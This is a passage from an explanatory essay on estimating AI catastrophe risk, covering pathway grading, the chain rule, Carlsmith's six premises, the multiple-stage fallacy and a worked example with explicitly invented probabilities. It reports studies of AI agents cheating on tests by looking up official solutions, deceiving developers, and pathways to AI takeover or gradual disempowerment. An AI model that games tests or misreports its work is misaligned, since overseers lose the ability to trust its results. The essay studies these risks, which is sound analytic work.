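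We also tend to remember the times experts wrongly called something impossible more than the times they were right, as they were about perpetual motion. Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong, such as the promises that fully driverless cars would be everywhere by about 2020.

Someone who thinks a step is far-fetched should be able to name an obstacle that others can examine, not just say it is the plot of a film. For example, titotal argues, roughly, that one step would need a process that nobody has demonstrated, and that the calculations are too hard to do without experiments.

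### "A superintelligence would find a way"

The opposite mistake is to answer every objection to a pathway by assuming the AI is intelligent enough to get around it. People who make this mistake say that if nanomachines don't work, the AI will find something else, and that if survivors hide, the AI will find them. The comparison with Stockfish supports such predictions only when we have independent reasons to expect the outcome, and an objection to a step is often an objection to one of those reasons.

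It helps to ask whether the speaker thinks a superintelligence would have any limits. Almost nobody believes it could send a signal faster than light, for example. Once we agree that it couldn't do some things, we need facts about chemistry, factories or human behaviour to judge whether it could carry out the particular step in question. If an argument would hold regardless of what those facts were, they can't support it.

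The phrase also contains an unstated forecast that someone will build an AI that capable. If the argument depends on that AI existing by 2035, that claim should be a separate step in the pathway, with its own grade. The harder the missing step, the more capable the AI has to be, and the less we can learn about it from existing systems.

Reassuring arguments can fill any gap the same way, with claims like "the engineers will fix it" or "society always adapts." If an optimist believes that developers would catch a dangerous model before release, we can ask how, and whether anyone has shown that the method works on a model that doesn't mention a third of the shortcuts it takes.

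It is still reasonable to think that a more capable AI would find routes that people have missed. That possibility belongs in the residual and doesn't raise the grade of any step we can name.

### Dating the verdict

METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down was sound evidence about experienced developers using the tools of early 2025. By February 2026, newer data in a METR progress report (2026) pointed to a speed-up. Anyone who had recorded the earlier finding as "AI slows programmers down", without a date, would then have held a false belief, even though the experiment was good.

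Each grade should therefore include a date and a note of what would change it. The notes for the steps above might look like this.

| Step | Grade, December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI models take shortcuts their developers didn't intend | Observed | Outside testers stop finding shortcuts in several new models in a row |
| AI speeds up AI research | Observed at Anthropic | The redacted evidence turns out to have another explanation, such as more computing power |
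| AI enables novices to do difficult laboratory work | Tested, inconclusive | A larger trial uses current models and gives participants more practice with them |
| An AI creates self-replicating nanomachines | Undemonstrated | Someone builds a simple artificial machine that copies itself from raw materials |
| An AI that has caused mass death goes on to cause extinction | Undemonstrated | Robots keep a power grid and its data centres running for months without human help |

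Filling in the last column in advance makes it harder to change the test later. A sceptic who has named a self-copying machine as the test can't easily dismiss one when it appears, and an advocate who has named a larger trial has to take the result seriously if AI again makes no difference.

The notes also show how soon to recheck each verdict. Calculations about fallout and farmland should hold for years unless the number of warheads changes greatly, but verdicts about what AI models can do need checking every few months. The trial with novices ran from June to August 2025, and two of its suppliers had released newer models before it ended.

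## Putting probabilities on the steps and combining them

After diagramming the pathways and grading the evidence for each step, an assessor can estimate the steps' probabilities and combine them. People disagree about the estimates and about whether the diagram has the right structure, but not about the rules for combining probabilities.

### The rules

The rule from the picnic extends to a pathway with any number of required steps. Call the steps S₁, S₂ and so on, up to Sₙ:

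P(all n steps) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | all the earlier steps)

The chain rule gives the probability that every step in an argument happens. For three steps, it is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where P means "the probability of" and the upright bar means "given". The later probabilities are hard to estimate because a world in which the earlier steps have happened may be very different from ours.

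Alternatives need a different rule. If A and B are two pathways to the same outcome, then:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction is needed because the sum double-counts futures in which both happen. With more than two pathways, the exact formula gets long, but the limits stay simple. As with the picnic, the total is never less than the largest single probability and never more than the sum of them all (or 100%, if the sum is higher).

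Suppose misuse has a 3% chance of causing a certain catastrophe by a certain date, and misalignment has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes it is between 5% and 8%. To narrow that range, suppose both require somebody to build very capable AI, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. If the AI is built, misuse has a 6% chance of causing the catastrophe and misalignment has a 10% chance, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does is then 6% + 10% − 0.6% = 15.4% if the AI is built, and half of that, 7.7%, overall.

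Writing the shared condition separately helps an assessor update both pathways when new evidence appears. If somebody builds the AI, the probability of each pathway doubles, and the total rises from 7.7% to 15.4%. An assessor who had treated the pathways as unrelated risks might update only one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known use of the chain rule in this field. Carlsmith estimated the chance that a certain kind of AI system would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. Each percentage assumes the premises above it are true.

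| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
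| This grows until they have permanently disempowered almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two estimates of 40% lower the total the most. On the difficulty of alignment, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thought testing would reveal many problems unless the system successfully deceived its developers. On the jump to disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity losing control of its future, and that people might well correct the problem before it went that far.

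Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without satisfying all six premises. For example, somebody might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He left out misuse.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Even with the first premise at 100%, his other five original numbers multiply to only 7.9%, so he must also have raised his probability for at least one later premise or for routes the six premises don't cover. After the past few years of AI progress, many readers would now put the first premise close to 100%, so the original 5% is best treated as a historical example of the method.

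### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people think this method is bound to produce numbers that are too low. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him about a 50% chance at each.

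By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump went on to win the nomination. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. He objects to the 50% for the later stages, which was supposed to assume that Trump had already passed the earlier ones.

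That error, failing to update on the earlier steps, is the first of three he describes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump had lasting support. If he did, he had a 90% chance of passing each stage. If he was a passing fad, he had a 40% chance. His chance at the first stage is then 50%, as Silver thought. But each success makes it more likely that the support is real, so his chances at the six stages should be 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. Multiplied together, they give 11%, about seven times the result of using 50% throughout. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two should have been put at 72%, which is close to the markets' estimate.

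Another error is to treat a step as required when there are other ways to reach the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, points out that Silver's final stage was a fight at the party convention. Trump won so many delegates beforehand that no fight took place.

The remaining error is avoiding extreme probabilities. Many people are reluctant to write down 99%, partly because they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. But if an event that really has a 90% chance of happening is split into 24 equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of about 99.6%. An estimator who cautiously writes 95% for each step gets a total of 29%. Someone who wants to make an event look unlikely can therefore do so by adding more steps.

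The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the probabilities is valid whenever the numbers are right. All three errors are mistakes about what to multiply, and Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that people shouldn't reason this way at all. Several commenters on his post objected that the word "fallacy" encourages people to dismiss any estimate made in stages without finding a mistake in it. One also quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, who remembered the top forecasters using this method all the time.

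In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies to Yudkowsky, who had used Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman says he had wanted cryonics to work, and that before building his model he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up. He also thinks that going through the steps helps people avoid planning as if nothing will go wrong.

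Carlsmith knew about the problem when he wrote his report. He replied that reducing an argument to one or two premises can also mislead, by hiding how many things the argument requires. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, so when somebody objects that an estimate involves this fallacy, we should ask which number is wrong or which step is optional.

### What the reviewers' numbers had in common

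It is hard to tell whether someone else has properly imagined the earlier steps coming true. One analyst looked for evidence in the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report had given for his premises. For each pair of premises, the analyst calculated whether reviewers who gave a higher probability for one also tended to give a higher probability for the other. The six premises make 15 pairs, and the correlation was positive in 13 of them. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of 13 or more being positive would be about 0.4%.

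The result suggests that reviewers who were more worried about one premise were generally more worried about the others. This is plausible, because a person who doubts that companies can resist commercial pressure will probably expect them both to build dangerous systems and to use them carelessly.

However, the analyst admitted that the correlations are not independent, because one very pessimistic reviewer can push up all 15. That may have happened here, since there were only about ten reviewers. One of them, Nate Soares, had given just three probabilities, for a shortened version of the argument. To fill in six columns, the analyst got five high numbers from two of these by dividing them evenly among five premises.

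A more basic limitation is that the correlations compare different people, while the error Yudkowsky describes is in one person's estimate. Even if two reviewers both imagined the earlier steps perfectly, one could still give every premise a higher probability than the other. The analysis therefore can't show that Carlsmith's 5% was too low, or that the steps are connected in the world as they are in people's opinions.

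If an early step that you thought unlikely happens, you should give more weight to the people who expected it, including their views about the later steps. Few people do this when the early step is only hypothetical.

### When survival needs many things to go right

Carlsmith's model has many requirements for catastrophe. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares turns this round and argues that the long list of requirements belongs to *survival*. He puts the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world within our lifetimes at more than 90%. In his simplified model, three kinds of things have to go right:

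- **The state of the world.** A leading organisation has a workable plan for using advanced AI safely and enough time to carry it out, and no government gets in the way.
- **The technical work.** Researchers notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before there is an advanced system to study.
- **The organisation itself.** The people in charge can tell real solutions from fake ones, and they don't leak the technology or split into rival groups.

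On this view a failure in any one of these areas can be enough for ruin, which makes ruin a disjunction.

Yudkowsky's three errors can occur here too, where they make the estimated chance of survival too low. Anyone can push that estimate towards zero by listing more things that have to go right. Soares raises this objection himself. He agrees that the requirements are correlated, since a society competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He therefore says that no list of problems can push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's response to Covid-19, which included banning private tests.

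Soares gives no numbers for the separate areas, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will handle AI competently, in which case each of the three areas has a 90% chance of going right. Otherwise each has a 20% chance. Averaged over both cases, each area has a 27% chance. If survival requires all three to go right, multiplying the three averages as if the areas were independent gives a 2% chance of survival. The correct figure is 8%, nearly all of it from the competent case. If the chance of competence is 50%, survival rises to 37%. The argument therefore depends mostly on one judgement about how people will behave, even though it appears to have many independent supports.

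Some of the requirements may also be optional. Soares concedes that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination between governments. In a comment, titotal complained that the model leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied with reasons for expecting that it would, such as how quickly the program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human skill at Go. Whether or not those reasons are convincing, the premise should be on the list with its own probability.

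Defenders of the disjunctive view have also been slow to publish a model that others can check. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates searched two forums for models that gave a probability to each step towards catastrophe, and found Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it that changed its numbers but largely kept its structure. This may be because the routes to disaster overlap so much that it is difficult to give each its own probability. That is a fair excuse for not having a precise model, but it also makes it hard to see how anyone could arrive at "more than 90%".

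Soares came closer in his review of Carlsmith's report. He gave 85% for the relevant systems arriving by 2070, 95% for alignment being too difficult, and 95% for catastrophe if both were true, which gives about 77%. Readers can check each estimate separately. But like Carlsmith, he multiplied the probabilities of successive steps, only with fewer steps and higher numbers, so his review doesn't supply the missing model of many separate routes to ruin.

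Crossing out one item at a time, as in a pathway diagram, and checking whether the outcome could still happen can help decide between the two argument structures. For example, catastrophe may not require strong incentives to build the systems, and survival may not require perfect secrecy at a leading company.

### Bentham's Bulldog and the five safeguards

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to settle whether someone has made these errors. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. The estimate assumes this will happen only if five possible ways of saving humanity all fail.

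| What might save us | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones fail | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses frighten people into shutting them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

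The Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying that each probability was explicitly conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that the estimate still contains all three errors.

Harms has a reasonable point about updating. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than the Bulldog expected, so the better methods are less likely to work too. If those also fail, companies may be careless or AI may be good at hiding its aims, so a timely shutdown looks less likely. If we lower the chance of success from 70% to 50% for better methods and from 60% to 40% for a shutdown, the total rises from 2.6% to 6.5%. But the condition "given that the earlier steps failed" doesn't determine how large the adjustment should be, and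 the Bulldog may have already made one.

Harms also objects to the Bulldog's habit of taking an "outside view" of each step, judging it by general experience instead of by its details. Someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence one year at a time might write 99% for every year because that sounds sensible, but this would give a 63% chance of doom over a hundred years. A number that seems modest for one step can be extreme when repeated a hundred times, and here it exaggerates the danger.

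The charge about alternatives is partly right. Harms lists several routes that the five safeguards don't clearly cover, including a gradual loss of human influence and a single rogue AI that holds humanity hostage while most others behave well. He also mentions misuse, but the Bulldog had estimated that separately, at 8%. If that figure and the 2.6% refer to the same outcome, the limits for alternatives put the combined risk between 8% and 10.6%, so the 2.6% alone leaves out most of the risk that the Bulldog believes in.

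As for avoiding extreme numbers, 60% and 70% are certainly middling, but that doesn't make them wrong. A critic has to give a reason for a different figure. Harms does this for ordinary training, arguing that people who train AI by rating its answers will teach it to say what they want to hear. That is an argument about AI, which we can test, and it is more useful than the name of a fallacy. (Both of them think the situation is dire. The Bulldog considers even a 2.6% risk insane.)

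### When each number is itself uncertain

So far, each step has had a single probability. An assessor torn between 10% and 90% for a step might write "50%", which hides that uncertainty. Bates argues that this kind of uncertainty makes a large difference.

Suppose a pathway has two required steps. We think the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and learning one wouldn't change our estimate of the other. The four equally likely combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The average is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. Yet in three of the four cases the risk is 9% or less, because one low probability makes the whole product low even if the other is high.

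If the steps are linked, so that both probabilities are high or both are low, the risk is either 81% or 1%, and the average rises to 41%. Uncertainty that the steps share can raise the average considerably, while separate uncertainty about each step leaves it unchanged.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the group's average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming somebody invents advanced AI. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each time drawing a random respondent's answer separately for each step and multiplying the results. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded from this that we probably live in a low-risk world, and gave a best estimate of 1.6%.

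The 1.6% depends heavily on the choice of average. The simple average of the simulations was about 9.6%, but Bates preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small risks a lot of influence. If a coin toss sends you into either a room where you have a 50% chance of dying or one where you have a 0.01% chance, your overall chance of dying is just over 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of about 1%. The simple average is the right one for deciding whether to play. The geometric mean can be a good way to combine several people's opinions about the same question, but that is a different task from averaging over the worlds we might be in.

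The simulations also mix different people's answers, which treats the steps as unrelated. They can pair a pessimist's answer to one question with an optimist's answer to the next, although people usually answer both with similar optimism or pessimism, as Carlsmith's reviewers seemed to do. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the simple average was 17.3%, and even the geometric version rose to 2.3%. Bates acknowledged that correlation between the steps is a serious weakness of the method.

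So the essay gives a good reason to show the spread of possible results along with the average, though it doesn't explain the risk away. If the risk is probably tiny but might be enormous, it is worth spending a lot to find out which, and a single figure such as 10% would hide that.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe the figures as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They argue that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion just because someone can imagine one.

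Their objection is strongest where there is no record of similar events or well-tested theory to work from. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of journeys, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. For superintelligent AI, there are no past cases to count, and no equation describes how companies and governments will behave.

Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40% by trying low and high values for his premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His reviewers' estimates varied more widely, with one at 3.5% and Soares at 77%. The 2022 tournament showed that forecasters' track records don't help to choose between such views. These estimates are too imprecise to support a law that would make sense at 5% but not at 4%.

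But numbers too unreliable to justify a restriction can't show that the risk is negligible either. A government that does nothing is still acting on a guess about the future. It can sometimes avoid relying on a precise figure by asking how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile. If independent safety tests would be worth their cost at a risk of 0.5%, they are worth it whether the true figure is 2% or 20%. An expensive ban may be worthwhile only towards the top of that range, in which case the unreliability matters a great deal.

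Estimating the steps can also be useful when nobody trusts the total. In Bates's survey, multiplying the steps gave an overall risk of 29.6% for the 14 respondents who called themselves experts and 18.7% for the whole group. The two sets of answers were close on most steps. They differed most on whether an AI that had started to do serious damage would go on to disempower humanity, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%. Two people who disagree about p(doom) could learn from the same exercise that they should be discussing whether anyone could contain such an AI. This works only if the model contains the right steps, because comparing answers won't reveal a route that nobody was asked about.

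### Checking an estimate

An assessor should write down a probability for the conclusion before looking at the steps, then compare it with the product of the step probabilities. Bates's respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly, against 18.7% from the steps. The experts gave 39.1% directly, against 29.6%. A gap doesn't show which figure is wrong. The steps may leave out a route that the person had vaguely in mind, or the person may have overlooked how much has to happen when answering directly. It also helps to merge some steps and estimate again. Carlsmith did this with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six.

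One way to check an estimate of catastrophe is to reverse the question and estimate the chance that things go well. Carlsmith also rewrote his argument as a series of ways to avoid catastrophe, but he got the new figures by subtracting the old ones from 100%. That can correct the tone of an argument, but it doesn't test the numbers. A more demanding version starts afresh by asking what has to happen for things to go well, as Soares does. The two estimates must then be consistent, as with Dung's two lists, and a 5% chance of catastrophe is inconsistent with a 40% chance of survival.

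**Varying each step.** The next table varies the probability of one premise at a time in Carlsmith's original estimate, holding the others fixed. The ranges are invented for illustration.

| Premise | Range tried | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| The systems are possible and affordable | 50–100% | 4.0–7.9% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 60–100% | 3.9–6.4% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 20–80% | 2.6–10.3% |
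| Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 40–90% | 3.2–7.1% |
| It grows into permanent disempowerment | 10–80% | 1.3–10.3% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 80–100% | 4.3–5.4% |

Doubling any one probability doubles the total, so a step matters most when its highest plausible value is many times its lowest. With these ranges, an hour spent studying whether people could stop a damaging AI would be more useful than one spent studying whether disempowerment is a catastrophe. An assessor should also vary the probabilities together. The total is 0.2% with every probability at the bottom of its range and 58% with every probability at the top. If the estimates were unrelated, either extreme would be very unlikely, but a person whose general outlook affects every estimate could end up near one of them.

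A risk estimate should come with a range and a statement of what it covers. "The risk is 5%" gives readers almost nothing to check. A fuller version of Carlsmith's 2021 result would be: "The risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 from power-seeking AI alone is about 5%. Plausible changes to the premises give anything from 1% to 40%. Routes outside the six premises might add one or two percentage points, and misuse is not included."

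## A full example: taking one mixed argument apart

Suppose somebody makes this argument at a public meeting:

> AI systems already cheat on their tasks. Stronger ones will do the same when the stakes are higher. Eventually, one of them will improve itself within days, build nanomachines and kill everyone.

The speaker argues from something researchers have documented to something nobody has come close to building. The speaker concludes with human extinction but gives no date, so we will count catastrophes that begin by 2100. The speaker also leaves out at least three premises: that an AI that cheats at its work would go on to do something that kills people, that it would have the access it needed, and that nobody would stop it in time.

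### What the evidence supports

Researchers have often observed AI systems cheating. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 test runs that AI agents had passed. A common way to cheat was to look up the official solution in a software project's history. On one set of programming tasks, they confirmed that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% of the tasks and the later Claude Fable 5 on 73%.

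The figure then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1, which weakens the apparent support for the claim that stronger systems will cheat too. The rate for OpenAI's models also rose and then fell, from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The newest models passed fewer of the tasks that allowed cheating, which explains a little of the fall, but on the tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still dropped from 67% to 11%. Test conditions varied between models, so these results don't prove that the newest ones are honest, but they undermine a simple forecast that cheating grows with ability. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models generally cheated less, though even the strongest cheated sometimes.

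"Higher stakes" could mean more pressure on the AI. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, while two Claude models never did. Telling the models that they had failed repeatedly, or threatening to shut them down, had no clear effect. One added sentence, saying that the specification took priority, ended the cheating in all 280 further attempts. Some of the cheating may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, which is a less alarming explanation than a drive to win at any cost. (GPT-5.6 Sol had also rejected every shortcut when Ozer and Nti merely asked about hypothetical ones, so a model's own account of what it would do is poor evidence.)

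A more natural reading of "higher stakes" is that AI systems will cheat in work where mistakes can kill people. That depends on what work people give them, so the argument needs a premise about how much authority AI agents will have.

The claim about self-improvement in days goes well beyond the evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, or 1.4 times as fast if other companies' models are included. Cotra thinks the finding is more dramatic than it sounds, because computing power also limits progress, so AI may have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall rate. But even her naive extrapolation takes up to a year to reach superintelligence. A year would give people far more opportunity to notice and respond than a few days would.

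No one has demonstrated nanomachines of the kind the speaker imagines. titotal's post on "diamondoid bacteria" describes researchers who hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Their only experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurry images of its surface.

The speaker, however, presents one unlikely pathway to catastrophe as if it were the only one. An AI could cause a catastrophe without nanomachines. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that killed everyone would need robots to replace the human workforce, but not necessarily nanomachines. Not every catastrophe requires an AI to improve itself in days, either.

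### Four pathways and one shared condition

**All the probabilities from here on are invented to show the method.** They are not estimates of the real risk.

"Catastrophe" will mean that AI contributes to the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, or that people permanently lose control of their future. Suppose there is a 60% chance that, by 2040, companies and governments will give capable agents wide authority, such as the power to run supply chains and spend large sums without approval. If they do, there are four pathways to catastrophe:

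- **Delegation (10%).** People hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen without hostile AI or any single great advance.
- **Misuse (8%).** Somebody uses AI to kill people on a massive scale.
- **Takeover (5%).** AI systems seize power over several months, using computers, factories and robots that already exist.
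- **Nanomachines (0.1%).** An AI improves itself in days and carries out the speaker's scenario.

We will treat the pathways as independent once agents have wide authority. The chance that none of them happens is then:

0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.7858

So there is a 21.42% chance that at least one happens if agents get wide authority. Multiplying by 60% gives an overall risk of 12.85%.

Without the nanomachine pathway, the same calculation gives **12.80%**. The nanomachine pathway alone gives 60% × 0.1%, or **0.06%**.

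A listener who judges the danger by the nanomachines alone will therefore arrive at a figure more than 200 times too low. This can happen in practice. According to titotal, Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the effective altruism movement, has cited the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk, calling it "patently ridiculous". Even if the phrase deserves that description, dropping the pathway lowers the total in our example by only a twentieth of a percentage point. (A listener who averages the four pathways, as people seem to do with lists, will also end up too low.)

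The assumption of independence has a limited effect on the total. However the pathways overlap, the total is at least 6%, the figure for delegation alone, and at most 13.86%, the sum of all four.

The shared condition is more questionable, because misuse doesn't really require it. If misuse had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in futures where agents don't get wide authority, the total would rise by 1.6 percentage points to 14.45%. We leave this out to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real assessment should include it.

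### Changing the outcome to extinction

The speaker predicted that everyone would die, which is a much stronger claim. For each pathway, we therefore need to estimate the chance that the catastrophe leads to extinction, however long that takes.

Suppose this chance is 1% for delegation. People who have lost control may still live comfortably, but they might have delegated something lethal. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, governments let fleets of drones defend their borders according to fixed rules. Each attack triggers another, leaders who try to reverse the process look weak, and the resulting war kills almost everyone.

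We use 2% for misuse. Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, judges that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, but the pathogens would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. We use 20% for a takeover, because an AI in power could pursue the survivors, and 90% for the nanomachines, because killing everyone is part of that scenario.

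| Pathway | Chance of extinction, given the catastrophe | Overall chance of catastrophe | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 1% | 6.00% | 0.060% |
| Misuse | 2% | 4.80% | 0.096% |
| Takeover | 20% | 3.00% | 0.600% |
| Nanomachines | 90% | 0.06% | 0.054% |
| Sum | | 13.86% | 0.810% |

Because the pathways can overlap, the chance of extinction by these routes is **at most 0.81%**.

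Nanomachines account for about 0.4% of the summed risk of catastrophe but about 7% of the summed risk of extinction. They contribute almost as much to the risk of extinction as delegation does, although delegation is a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

Now suppose the probability of the nanomachines is 1% instead of 0.1%. The total risk of catastrophe barely changes, rising from 12.85% to 13.28%, but the upper limit for extinction rises by more than half, from 0.81% to 1.30%.

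A pathway can therefore be negligible for one outcome and important for another. Someone planning for catastrophes in general can ignore the nanomachines, but an estimate of extinction risk has to include them. This makes the extinction estimate less reliable, because the estimated probability of a step nobody has demonstrated could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### What a sceptic and a pessimist would change

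A sceptic might accept that agents will get wide authority, since companies already want them to do more, but doubt that the loss of control would be permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. A recession, a serious accident or an election could interrupt it. The sceptic might also cite the recent fall in cheating by AI systems as a reason to doubt that they will try to take over. Neither point bears on what people might do with AI, so the sceptic's view of the risk from misuse stays the same.

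A pessimist might argue that competition makes wide authority almost inevitable. Like Mowshowitz, they might see no clear bottleneck to stop AI research from accelerating further. Faster progress could make a takeover more likely even if nanomachines are impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki call self-improvement a possible "risk amplifier", but add that it could also strengthen defences.

The pessimist would also raise the chance that losing control leads to extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that genocides show how little technology a ruler needs to destroy a population. This is a good reason to think an AI in control could kill everyone, but it doesn't show that the AI would want to.

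| | Original | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get wide authority by 2040 | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Delegation | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Misuse | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Takeover | 5% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Nanomachines | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| Extinction, if delegation causes a catastrophe | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Extinction, if there is a takeover | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| **Total risk of catastrophe** | **12.85%** | **6.2%** | **50.7%** |
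| **Total risk of extinction, at most** | **0.81%** | **0.17%** | **33.4%** |

The sceptic thinks nanomachines are a hundred times less likely than we did, and a takeover is ten times less likely, but still puts the risk of catastrophe at about half our original estimate. Most of that risk comes from misuse.

The pessimist doesn't need the nanomachines either. Leaving them out lowers the pessimist's risk of catastrophe from 50.7% to 50.3%, and the limit for extinction from 33.4% to 32.5%.

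If these two people met, they would probably argue about nanomachines, the most striking part of the speech. But if the pessimist convinced the sceptic only about nanomachines, the sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise only from 6.2% to 6.7%. Convincing the sceptic about takeover instead would raise it to 27.5%.

### Which safeguard helps with which pathway

The next table uses the original numbers and halves one probability at a time. Nobody knows whether any of these safeguards would halve the risk it addresses, so the table shows only where the same proportional reduction would help most.

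| Probability halved | Example of a safeguard | Catastrophe | Extinction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.85% | 0.81% |
| Wide authority | Require human approval for important actions | 6.43% | 0.41% |
| Delegation | Keep people trained to run essential services | 10.23% | 0.78% |
| Misuse | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | 10.80% | 0.76% |
| Takeover | Restrict agents' access and monitor what they do | 11.61% | 0.51% |
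| Nanomachines | Limit how far AI can improve itself unsupervised | 12.83% | 0.78% |

Halving the probability of the shared condition halves the probability of every scenario that depends on it, at least in this simplified model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a highly capable system can analyse a problem and recommend an action without having permission to carry it out. Withholding that permission would reduce some of the benefits of AI agents, and it works only if the people who approve the actions can properly assess them.

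Among the individual pathways, delegation is the best target for preventing a catastrophe, while takeover is by far the best for preventing extinction. Delegation is awkward to address because, as Chin explains, gradual loss of control doesn't come from one system or one event. There may be no faulty AI to repair. Much of the work would have to be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

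Better alignment would help mainly against a takeover, while screening DNA orders might help against two pathways. The post on robotic infrastructure suggests shutting down DNA synthesis laboratories to stop an AI from building nanomachines, and a cult trying to make a virus might need the same laboratories. A government could therefore screen orders to prevent misuse and gain some protection against nanomachines, even if it considers them implausible.

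A successful safeguard can also make the remaining danger look worse. Eliminating misuse would lower the risk of catastrophe to 8.75% and the limit on extinction risk to 0.71%. But the chance that a catastrophe, if one happened, would lead to extinction could rise from about 6% to about 8%, because many of the catastrophes we prevented would have been ones people were likely to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise judging a safeguard by its effect on the total risk.

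### The argument in honest form

The speaker could keep the opening point about cheating and still give a serious warning. Because the percentages in this example are invented, the rewritten argument leaves them out:

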